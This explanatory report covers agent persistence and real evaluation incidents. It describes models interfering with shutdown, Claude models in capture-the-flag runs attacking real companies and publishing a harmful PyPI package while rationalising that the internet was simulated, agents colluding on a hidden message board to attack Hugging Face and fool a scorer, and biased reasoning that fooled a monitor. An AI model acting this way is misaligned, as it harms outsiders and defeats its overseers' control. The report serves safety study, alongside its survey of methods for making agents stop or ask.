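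Newer models resist drift better when they start a run themselves. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit in the same simulation and sent them messages urging greener investments. The newer models hardly drifted in 30 steps. The researchers also had them take over from GPT-4o mini, giving them the record of a run in which it had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

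In a harder version, GPT-4o mini's record was longer and included a planned change of goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most other models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the old shares. As with the useless search results, a correct judgement did not lead to the corresponding action.

Unclear instructions may explain part of this. GPT-5-mini had trouble after taking over from GPT-4o mini until the researchers stated that its instructions also covered shares the fund already held. The effect also depends on the setting. When Menon and colleagues had agents order a queue of patients in a simulated emergency room, most of the newer models recovered fully from inherited drift. Sorting a queue involves fewer choices than managing a fund, which may make recovery easier.

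### Working on after a shutdown notice

A dispute about experiments from 2025 also centres on unclear instructions. Researchers gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their computer. Some models interfered with the shutdown and kept working, sometimes even when told to allow it.

Other researchers replied that the instructions were ambiguous. The models had to finish all the problems and also accept a shutdown that would prevent this, and the instructions didn't specify which took priority. When these researchers specified that the shutdown did, the models they tested complied in every run. The models also complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the problems.

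The first group agreed that the models were mainly trying to finish their task, not to survive, but it had found that similar clarifications did not remove the behaviour in every model. In a separate exchange with a commenter, one of the researchers who had replied argued that if developers can set an agent's priorities in plain language, they can tell it to put accepting shutdown first, which makes the worst outcomes easier to avoid. The commenter thought that almost any task gives a capable agent a reason to avoid being stopped, and that forbidding each unwanted behaviour in the instructions is unlikely to work for long. Compliance with one wording in one setting is weak evidence against the commenter's view.

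Ambiguity may also explain some of the persistence in ImpasseBench. The agents could always hand in unverified work, but an instruction to ask for help makes it clearer that leaving the bug unrepaired is acceptable. Ambiguity is less likely to explain why agents in the search experiments largely ignored an explicit rule for when to answer.

### The goal or the recent activity

An agent might persist because it is still pursuing its goal, or because its context is full of one activity, which makes more of that activity the most likely continuation. The shutdown experiments seem to support the first explanation. The models had been solving maths problems in both versions of the experiment, but they did not resist shutdown in the version where the problems were finished.

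Menon and colleagues tested whether an agent's recent activity can outweigh its stated goal. They let an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its original instructions to make the goal reducing emissions, and left the record of its earlier actions unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched.

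Very small models can become more likely to repeat an action just because it is in their context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. When an agent's tool call fails, the software usually adds the call and its error message to the context. When there were four possible actions, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the failure was added to the context.

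To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not reveal whether the call had worked. Most of the increase remained, and the wording of the call accounted for 83% of the effect. The models were therefore mainly copying text, and a clearer error message would not have helped much. Telling the models not to repeat the call did not help either. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it returned the model to the context that had produced the mistake. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

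Other work finds similar tendencies in agents that act over many turns. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that a model in the same situation imitates its earlier responses more strongly when its context is longer. *DeLoop* (2026) reports that agents keep repeating actions even when they work from summaries designed to preserve what they have already tried. Agents can also continue an activity without a stated goal. When Liu and colleagues removed the task description, agents still took the next obvious step.

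The ImpasseBench runs seem to show both kinds of persistence. When the connection was lost early and the agent had no option to ask for help, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an average of 74.0 further calls after it had sufficient evidence to stop, and only 5.9% of them exactly repeated an earlier call from that period. Haiku seems to have kept looking for a way to finish the repair, though its differently worded commands may have repeated the same idea. Kimi K2.5 made an average of 70.6 further calls, of which 79.3% were exact repeats, so it seems to have been stuck in a loop.

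The effects of adding an option to ask for help only partly fit this reading. With the option, Haiku made only 3.0 further calls, while Kimi still made 44.8, most of them repeats. But Gemini 3.5 Flash also made only 3.0, even though 73.4% of its 36.6 further calls without the option were repeats. Repetition alone therefore does not show that an agent has lost track of its goal or that it will ignore an alternative such as asking for help.

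## Agents that treated the real internet as part of an exercise

In those experiments, an agent that failed to stop could not harm anyone outside. In 2026, several agents carried on in the same way against real organisations during *capture-the-flag* exercises, which developers use to measure how well a model can hack. The model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a piece of secret text, the "flag".

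Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes how Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity exercises. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity.

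One outside company built all four exercises. According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. The instructions also set no limit on where the model could look for the flag. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours and did not use the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released models. Attacking was the assigned task, so the model could only tell that it should stop from signs that a target was not part of the exercise.

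### What the four models did

Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet early in its run and decided to publish a harmful software package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. It noted that on the real internet this would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the genuine certificates that secured its connections. It also took the date, 2026, as proof that the scene was staged. It took more than a thousand further actions to get the package published, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package less than an hour after it was published, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it, and the model used one of them to get into a security company's database. Mythos 5 mistook the security scanners that installed the package for scripted actors in the exercise.

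Claude Opus 4.7 worked on its practice target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag. It then found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It wrote that the company's website and users were real, but assumed that the site belonged to the exercise because the names were similar and it could reach the site from the exercise network. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. In three other runs, Opus 4.7 mistook the same company for its target.

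An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its practice target when the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for it and reached the internet. It used about 50,000 tokens considering whether this internet was real, ran tests, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It then assumed that nearby machines were other contestants' targets and broke into one company's systems. About 600 actions after concluding that it was in a replica, it recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

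The fourth model, an early version of Opus 4.6, accidentally made its target unreachable. It recognised that it could no longer complete the task and tried to abandon it, but the command for doing so failed because of a fault in Anthropic's testing software. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also kept looking for the flag, entered a third party's machine and read one person's private information. The run ended only when its token budget ran out. The model never called its surroundings a simulation. It described its targets as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages and considered that they might not be in 1%.

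Mythos 5 and the research model explained away signs that they were on the real internet, while Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was real but did not check whether it had permission. The early Opus 4.6 seems to have had a rule to stop when a task was impossible, but no working way to follow it.

### Evidence in isolation and in context

To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the real internet, Anthropic showed each tool output the model had received to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It had described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and had not addressed the question in 27%.

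Some of this difference is reasonable. The copies were asked directly, and they had not read the statement that there was no internet access. That statement is a good reason to expect a simulation at first, but enough evidence should overcome that expectation. Suppose a model is at first 99% sure that the internet is simulated, and each new output is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds in favour of the real internet start at 1 to 99 and double with each output, so after seven outputs they are 128 to 99 and the real internet is the better guess. This calculation assumes that the outputs are independent. A perfect replica would produce all of them, but a replica that good is very improbable.

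As the run went on, Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might have real effects. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model decided to publish the package, it said in about 88% of its answers that they might. That share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package.

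The answers also changed when the software replaced the long history with a summary, as it does when a transcript outgrows the context. After the second summary, the share of answers that acknowledged a possible real effect rose from near zero to about 40%. Summaries can also turn a guess into an apparent fact. In the separate incident at AISI, where Mythos 5 acted against real people, Järviniemi and colleagues report that those people appeared as "personas" in the summaries. A model that resumes work from such a summary no longer sees how weak the original reasons for the guess were. But the misleading wording cannot be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 still continued when the researchers replaced it in their reruns.

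The research model's mistake was more excusable than Mythos 5's, because some of its evidence did suggest a simulation, such as replies that arrived implausibly fast. It also took the question more seriously than Mythos 5, which never systematically tested whether its environment was real. Even so, separate copies of the research model judged 66% of its observations to be signs of a real internet, while the model itself had labelled 31% that way. When Anthropic replayed the period in which the model debated the question, it again concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

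### Cues, plain statements and reminders

Anthropic also used resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing what came before. It reran Mythos 5 from two early points, one before the model had done any harm and one where it was about to commit to publishing the package. The researchers edited the preceding tool output to include signs that the internet was either real or simulated.

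At the later point, signs of a real internet raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real, from about 11% to 88%. But it still went on to act outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, whichever signs it had seen. The signs made no significant difference to its actions at the earlier point either. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at either the real registry or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

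This doesn't establish that the model thought its target was probably real. At the end of these reruns, Anthropic asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It acknowledged a possible effect in 17% of answers when the reruns included signs of a real internet, compared with 10% without any edits. The margins of error overlap. The signs may therefore have changed what the model mentioned more than what it thought likely.

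The effect was much larger when the researchers added one line to the tool output stating that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 then abandoned its original route to publishing the package in every rerun, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish it. In the reruns of the AISI incident, Järviniemi and colleagues added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 facts that had not stopped Mythos 5, and it then continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

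The model was also more likely to stop if it had read an instruction recently. Anthropic inserted a user message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When this reminder was the last thing in the context, the model stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% if it had taken one turn since the reminder, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research model incidents.

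Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. It resembles the results of Menon and colleagues, whose weaker agents kept pursuing profit after the researchers rewrote their instructions. But all these replays began partway through a harmful course of action, so they do not measure how well the same sentence would work at the start of a run, before the model has a plan to continue.

### Permission and a way out

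Signs that its target was a real company had no effect on Opus 4.7, which already accepted that it was. The model answered yes 89% of the time when Anthropic asked at various points whether the company was real, and 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation. When it had to divide 100% among three explanations of what it was attacking, it gave an average of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

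In reruns without edits, Opus 4.7 acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed a business several years old made almost no difference (67%). When a notice from the site stated that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining cases involved only reading. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore had some tendency to respect a refusal of permission, but it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

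When Anthropic asked the model who had granted it authorisation and whether that authorisation covered a real company's production system, the model also conceded every time that it lacked authorisation. This is weaker evidence than the effect of the notice, because the question was leading and language models tend to agree with their users.

The research model's decision to stop was unusual. When the researchers reran it from the point where it had recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. But if the model tends to keep the same interpretation throughout a run, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. The model never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name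 with a fictitious one, and it always did when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real.

This model had no way to abandon its task. In another set of reruns, Anthropic gave it a command for ending the task if the environment had failed. Anthropic required it to give a valid reason and promised that it would not be penalised. When rerun from the point where it had discovered that its target was gone, the model quit within four turns every time. From the later point where it had been debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time.

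The agents in ImpasseBench likewise gave up much sooner when they could ask a person for help. When the research model had no way out of its task and Anthropic showed it only unambiguous signs of a real internet, it attacked no real systems but always began to search for simulated ones. More searching gives such a model more chances to mistake a real system for a simulated one.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

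In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On this account, the models had acted on a false but arguably reasonable belief, since they had been told there was no internet access. The company was also encouraged that its most recent model, the research model, had stopped on its own. That is much less encouraging now, because the model was later found to stop in only 5.5% of reruns.

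By September, Anthropic had withdrawn this account. It now attributes the incidents to *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and *recklessness*, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It also conceded that it should not have relied only on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

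Some of Mythos 5's answers varied with things that have no bearing on whether the internet is real, so an honest false belief would explain much of what it wrote but not all of it. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers under normal conditions and 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it gave a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered this to 1–2% or less when challenged, although it had received no new evidence.

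Even if 5% had been a fair estimate, it was reckless to take a one in twenty chance of releasing harmful software to the public for a practice exercise. Mythos 5 sometimes seemed to disregard whether the internet was real. In five places it responded to signs that it was real by noting that its next step would work either way, though none of these steps was itself harmful.

AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion about their own incident, in which internet access was deliberately left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues call the model's reasoning "motivated", and think the motive was probably to complete the task. When they asked it whether the person it had targeted was real, 34% of its answers included the argument that an exercise has to be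 solvable, so the person had to be part of it. In 17%, it argued that a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, which treats a reason not to attack outsiders as evidence that nobody is one. Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

Anthropic thinks its models may have learned during training to assume that a situation is simulated whenever they are unsure, but it did not find a definite cause. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application was simulated, which was correct because these were mock-ups. Milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training did not consistently reward them. Anthropic also thinks its decision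 to leave some alignment training out of the final version probably contributed.

Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a language model that reads transcripts and flags harmful behaviour, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the agent's reasoning and about 50% when the researchers removed that reasoning.

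### What the models may have believed

It is much less certain that Mythos 5 privately doubted the simulation than that its reasoning was biased. Anthropic looked for such doubts with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that converts a network's internal activity into a written description. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the description contained a signal that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. Another tool compares a network's activity with the activity that normally comes before a given word. It detected activity associated with words like "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described a simulation and 8.2% in a comparison set.

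Anthropic considers these results inconclusive by themselves. The autoencoder's descriptions can include made-up details, and some have an innocent reading. For example, it described some of the model's answers as "building a justification for continuing", which may mean that the model was rationalising or only that the text argued for continuing. Only about 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless gave a stable signal of rationalisation. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

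The evidence for biased reasoning comes mainly from comparing the model's answers across different conditions, and these comparisons are valid regardless of what the model believed. But Anthropic designed the comparisons and used language models to classify most of the results. AISI's work is only a partial check because it concerns a different incident and the two groups shared findings.

METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees have (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). METR had apparently not published its findings by early December. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and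 Barnes, 2026), which METR published separately in October, is based only on the company's own report.

### Newer models in simulated incidents

To see how common such behaviour is, Anthropic built simulated exercises in which the flag could be found only outside the stated scope. A language model simulated the environment and tried to elicit bad behaviour. A run counted as severely harmful if the model being tested, for example, faked an identity, planted harmful software or broke into an outsider's system. Anthropic also set ordinary programming tasks that a model could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its *sandbox*, the closed environment in which it runs. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 simulated exercises of their own and counted attempts to deliver harmful code to an outside party.

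| Model | Severe harm in Anthropic's exercises (%) | Tried to leave the sandbox (%) | Tried to deliver harmful code in AISI's exercises (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 | not tested |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 | not tested |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 | not tested |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 | 8 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 | 60 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 | not tested |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 | 1 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 | 0.3 |

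Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on all three measures. But in Anthropic's exercises they caused severe harm more often than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its models in every scenario, although Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often.

Older models may have done less harm partly because they were less able to. When Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did not complete an attack in AISI's exercises, they mainly cited a practical obstacle in their reasoning. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mainly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. Among the other models AISI tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code in 32% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, while GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did.

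In July, Anthropic thought a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether. In its simulated exercises, which did state the scope, Mythos 5 still caused severe harm in 82% of runs. However, these exercises had no solution within the scope, while the real ones may have had one.

Replaying the real transcripts with newer models gave mixed results. Opus 5 declined the next step every time when it took over from Mythos 5 at the point of committing to the package, but almost never when it took over from the research model as that model began to engage its target's neighbours. Mythos 5.1 declined in roughly 75% to 85% of replays across the three incidents tested.

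A basic weakness of the simulations is that a model is right when it calls them simulated. In every run where Mythos 5 caused severe harm in Anthropic's exercises, it had described either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also caused severe harm only after calling the environment a simulation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% result may not predict what it would do on the real internet.

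A model can also behave well because it suspects that its alignment is being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of AISI's runs, while the newer Anthropic models considered it far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

This problem seems to be growing. In the November 2026 audits that cheema discusses, awareness of a test shaped what Mythos 5.2 did in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures do not measure how often Mythos 5.2 would attack an outsider.

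### The attack on Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, a false belief about the target played little part. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, and they were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. They recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were inclined to help their peers, so better evidence that Hugging Face was real would probably not have stopped them. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the attack,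 none of the company's production models took part, but a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in scoring attacked in 38% of runs.

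## Methods for making a system stop or ask

An agent can be given a tool for asking a person or a command for abandoning a task, but it may not use them. Some researchers have therefore designed agents to act more cautiously when conditions are unfamiliar. Others have changed the situations an agent trains in, or the reward it gets for stopping.

### A reward written for grass and dirt

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that designers write a reward with particular conditions in mind. In its example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward favours short routes and penalises grass. She never thought of lava, so the reward has no penalty for it. If lava lies on the shortest route, a robot that optimises the reward as written drives into it.

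Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, but as good evidence only for the conditions she wrote it for. The robot works out which intended rewards would have led a fairly competent designer to write this one for a world of grass and dirt. Alice might have written the same reward whether she hated lava or didn't mind it, so the robot can't infer from the missing penalty how she feels about lava.

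To put this into a formula, describe a route by a list of features φ, such as the number of squares of each terrain it crosses, and a reward by a list of weights w, one per feature. The reward for a route is w · φ. Alice states the weights w̃ for a training world M. Let φ̃ be the average features of the routes that w̃ produces in M. The probability that w is what she intended is then

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × e^(β w · φ̃) / Z(w).

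P(w) is the probability the robot gave to w beforehand, and β is how competent it assumes Alice to be. The exponential is large if the stated reward leads to behaviour that is good by the standard of w. Z(w) adds up the same quantity over all the rewards Alice could have stated, so w gains probability only if the reward she chose leads to better behaviour by that standard than the alternatives would have.

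The training world has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is 0 whatever Alice states. The weight for lava therefore affects neither the exponential nor Z(w). If the robot began with independent uncertainty about each weight, its uncertainty about lava does not change.

Suppose that a shortcut over unseen terrain saves 2 points and that the robot sees a 50% chance that this terrain costs 10. A literal reading of the reward makes the shortcut worth 2 points. With the uncertainty included, it is worth

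2 − 0.5 × 10 = −3,

so the robot goes round.

But averaging does not always produce caution. If the terrain has a 10% chance of subtracting 10 points, the shortcut is worth 2 − 1 = 1 point on average, so the robot takes it. It also takes the shortcut if the terrain is as likely to add 10 points as to subtract 10, because the two possibilities cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning on the average amounts to planning with a single reward, which discards the uncertainty. Their robot instead samples possible rewards and picks the route with the best worst-case score. If the sample includes a reward under which the terrain subtracts 10 points, the shortcut's worst case is −8 and the robot goes round, even if that reward has only a 10% probability.

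To identify the worst case among the sampled rewards, the designer must choose a point of comparison. If all the sampled rewards give the starting position the same value, the robot tends to stay there when their values for everything else differ widely. In preliminary tests, comparing with the robot's usual behaviour in the training world worked best, perhaps because the training and test worlds were very similar.

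The main tests used small grid worlds. The training world was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test world was lava. When the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. In a related test, two sensors had always agreed in training but gave different readings for lava, and one of them gave the same reading for lava as for the target. The robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed.

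In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 numbers whose pattern depended on the terrain. The method still worked about as well when Alice's reward was calculated directly from these numbers. It worked much less well when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target. The tidying robot has the same problem if its vision system labels police tape as litter before anything else can assess it.

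Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect the robot to need to ask its designer follow-up questions. Their version covers only rewards that add up features, and it must repeatedly solve a planning problem. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any set of rewards for which the robot can approximately update its probabilities. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the robot infers the intended reward from all of them. If one of those environments contained lava, the reward written for it would also be evidence about lava.

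All these versions need a system that uses a reward to choose its actions. The CoinRun agent used its reward only during training, to learn a policy that maps pixels to movements, so doubts about the reward would no longer change how it moves.

### Asking a mentor

A system that doesn't plan with a reward can still hand a decision to someone else. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when this can guarantee safety. Their agent faces a series of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe (any irreparable harm), and the agent's overall chance is the product of these probabilities. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each situation has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 of them (0.999^1000).

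The agent's *regret* is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The aim is for regret to approach zero as T grows, while the share of steps on which the agent asks also approaches zero. The agent never observes how safe an action was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some reason to apply them elsewhere. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*:

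|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

Here μ(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action y in situation x, m(x) is what the mentor would do in x, and L is a constant. If two situations are similar, using the mentor's action from one in the other reduces safety only slightly.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a mentor who would certainly avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and knowing the safe action in one section gives no information about the next. The agent never asks in most sections, so it has to guess in them. A single wrong guess adds very little risk, but there are so many that the total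 probability of catastrophe approaches one.

The guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. (This holds if the family has a finite Littlestone dimension, or if it has a finite VC dimension and the situations are not too concentrated.) The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random moments and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers, which keeps mistakes rare. Before taking an action that a policy recommends, it finds the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. If the two situations differ too much, it asks the mentor instead, which limits the harm from each mistake.

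When n numbers describe each situation and the agent runs for T steps, the bound on regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million steps and n = 1, the bound on questions is about 100,000, or one every ten steps. For n = 50, as in the harder lava test, it is about 934,000, so the agent might ask on 93% of steps. These figures leave out constants and other factors, and an agent may ask fewer questions than the bound allows. But when n is large, the bound guarantees little independence unless the agent runs for an extremely long time.

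The guarantee also compares the agent only with its mentor, so the mentor has to be safe. It depends, too, on a similarity measure that distinguishes safe situations from dangerous ones. When Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its practice target, a measure based on names would have given the model no reason to ask. Plaut and colleagues left open whether a similar guarantee is possible when actions have lasting effects on later situations and the agent gets only one attempt, as is the case for most agents doing real work.

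### Asking too late in CoinRun

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested how well an agent trained in the usual way can tell when to ask for help. They trained one CoinRun agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, and a mentor agent with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and the mentor chose the next move whenever a measure of uncertainty crossed a threshold.

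Five of the measures used the probabilities or scores that the agent gave to its possible actions. One made the agent ask for help when its most probable action was less probable than in most of its training. All five performed similarly and did better than no help, even when the agent asked very rarely. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin, and seldom when it came across a coin in the middle of a level.

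The researchers then tried a detector of unusual observations, which did better than the five measures, particularly when it used the agent's internal representation of the scene instead of the raw image. But an agent that asked for help at random moments did about as well as the best detector, and clearly better than the five measures. Its requests were spread over the whole level, so it got some help before it reached the coin.

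To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies on the test levels, solely to decide when to ask. Developers could not do this in practice because they don't have the test conditions in advance. Both policies did far better than every other method. The policy that received the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it was out of view. The policy that received only the first agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% with it out of view. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

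Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. That may be slightly too strong, since Langosco and colleagues found that their agent reached the coin somewhat more often than one that only ran right would have. But it explains why the agent asked for help at the wrong times. A misplaced coin does not make the agent uncertain, because the agent runs right with or without a coin. Any method that relies on the agent's own uncertainty will miss changes that the agent learned to ignore in training. The experiment also did not account for the mentor's time, so it does not show how often asking would be worthwhile.

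### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) builds caution into how an idealised agent plans. The agent holds many *world-models*, each a hypothesis about which observations and rewards will follow its actions, and updates their probabilities as it learns. At each step, it collects its most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how pessimistic the agent is. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward across these models.

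On its own, this agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor. To decide whether to defer, it picks a world-model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to calculate the reward the mentor would get. The mentor chooses the action if that reward exceeds the agent's pessimistic estimate of its own reward by a random margin, or if the agent's estimate is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of deferring approaches zero.

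Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, provided that the agent's models are rich enough to detect it. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w_E.

Here w_E is the initial probability of a world-model that matches the real world until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish this model from the truth. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps this model among those it considers. The worst case for causing E is then zero reward, so the agent either does something else or leaves the choice to its mentor.

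Nobody has to describe E in advance or even know that it is dangerous. For the tidying robot, E could be the first time anyone rolls under police tape. The mentor may still cause E, so the guarantee prevents a catastrophe only if the mentor can be trusted not to cause one.

Under this formula, if w_E is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999, and the agent then has to take a huge number of far-fetched disasters into account. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids useful novelties too. A long period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can reduce this problem, because it raises the probability of the true model and of the models that have agreed with it so far. Even so, Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which planning for the very worst case did more harm than good.

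A pessimistic agent can do better than its mentor rather than just copy it. In one example, a mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns 1 point and tails half a point. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. But the agent as defined can run only with very simple sets of models, and the results on its performance hold only in the long run, with no estimate of how long that is.

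### An adversary that chooses the levels

Caution during use can waste time or leave useful work undone whenever a situation is new. Developers can avoid some of this by finding the ambiguous situations during training. In minimax regret training, an adversary (a program that selects practice levels) looks for the levels where the policy has the highest regret. Regret is the reward the best possible policy would earn in a level minus the reward the current policy earns.

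In the coin game, an agent that always runs right has a regret of 0 when the coin is at the end and 10 when it is elsewhere. An adversary that finds levels of the second kind, however rare they are, will keep presenting levels with a regret of 10 until the agent learns to follow the coin.

An adversary that looked for low rewards instead of high regret could keep choosing levels where the coin is out of reach. Every policy gets a reward of 0 on those levels, so the agent learns nothing by practising on them. Their regret is also 0, because even the best possible policy gets no reward.

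Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an ideal version of this training prevents goal misgeneralization, and they tested practical versions in three maze games. In one game, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in a corner. In another, it looked for cheese that was usually on a dish, and in the third, it looked for chests that it had to open with keys. The simpler adversary stored the levels with the highest regret so far and replayed them. A more advanced one also made small random changes to the stored levels.

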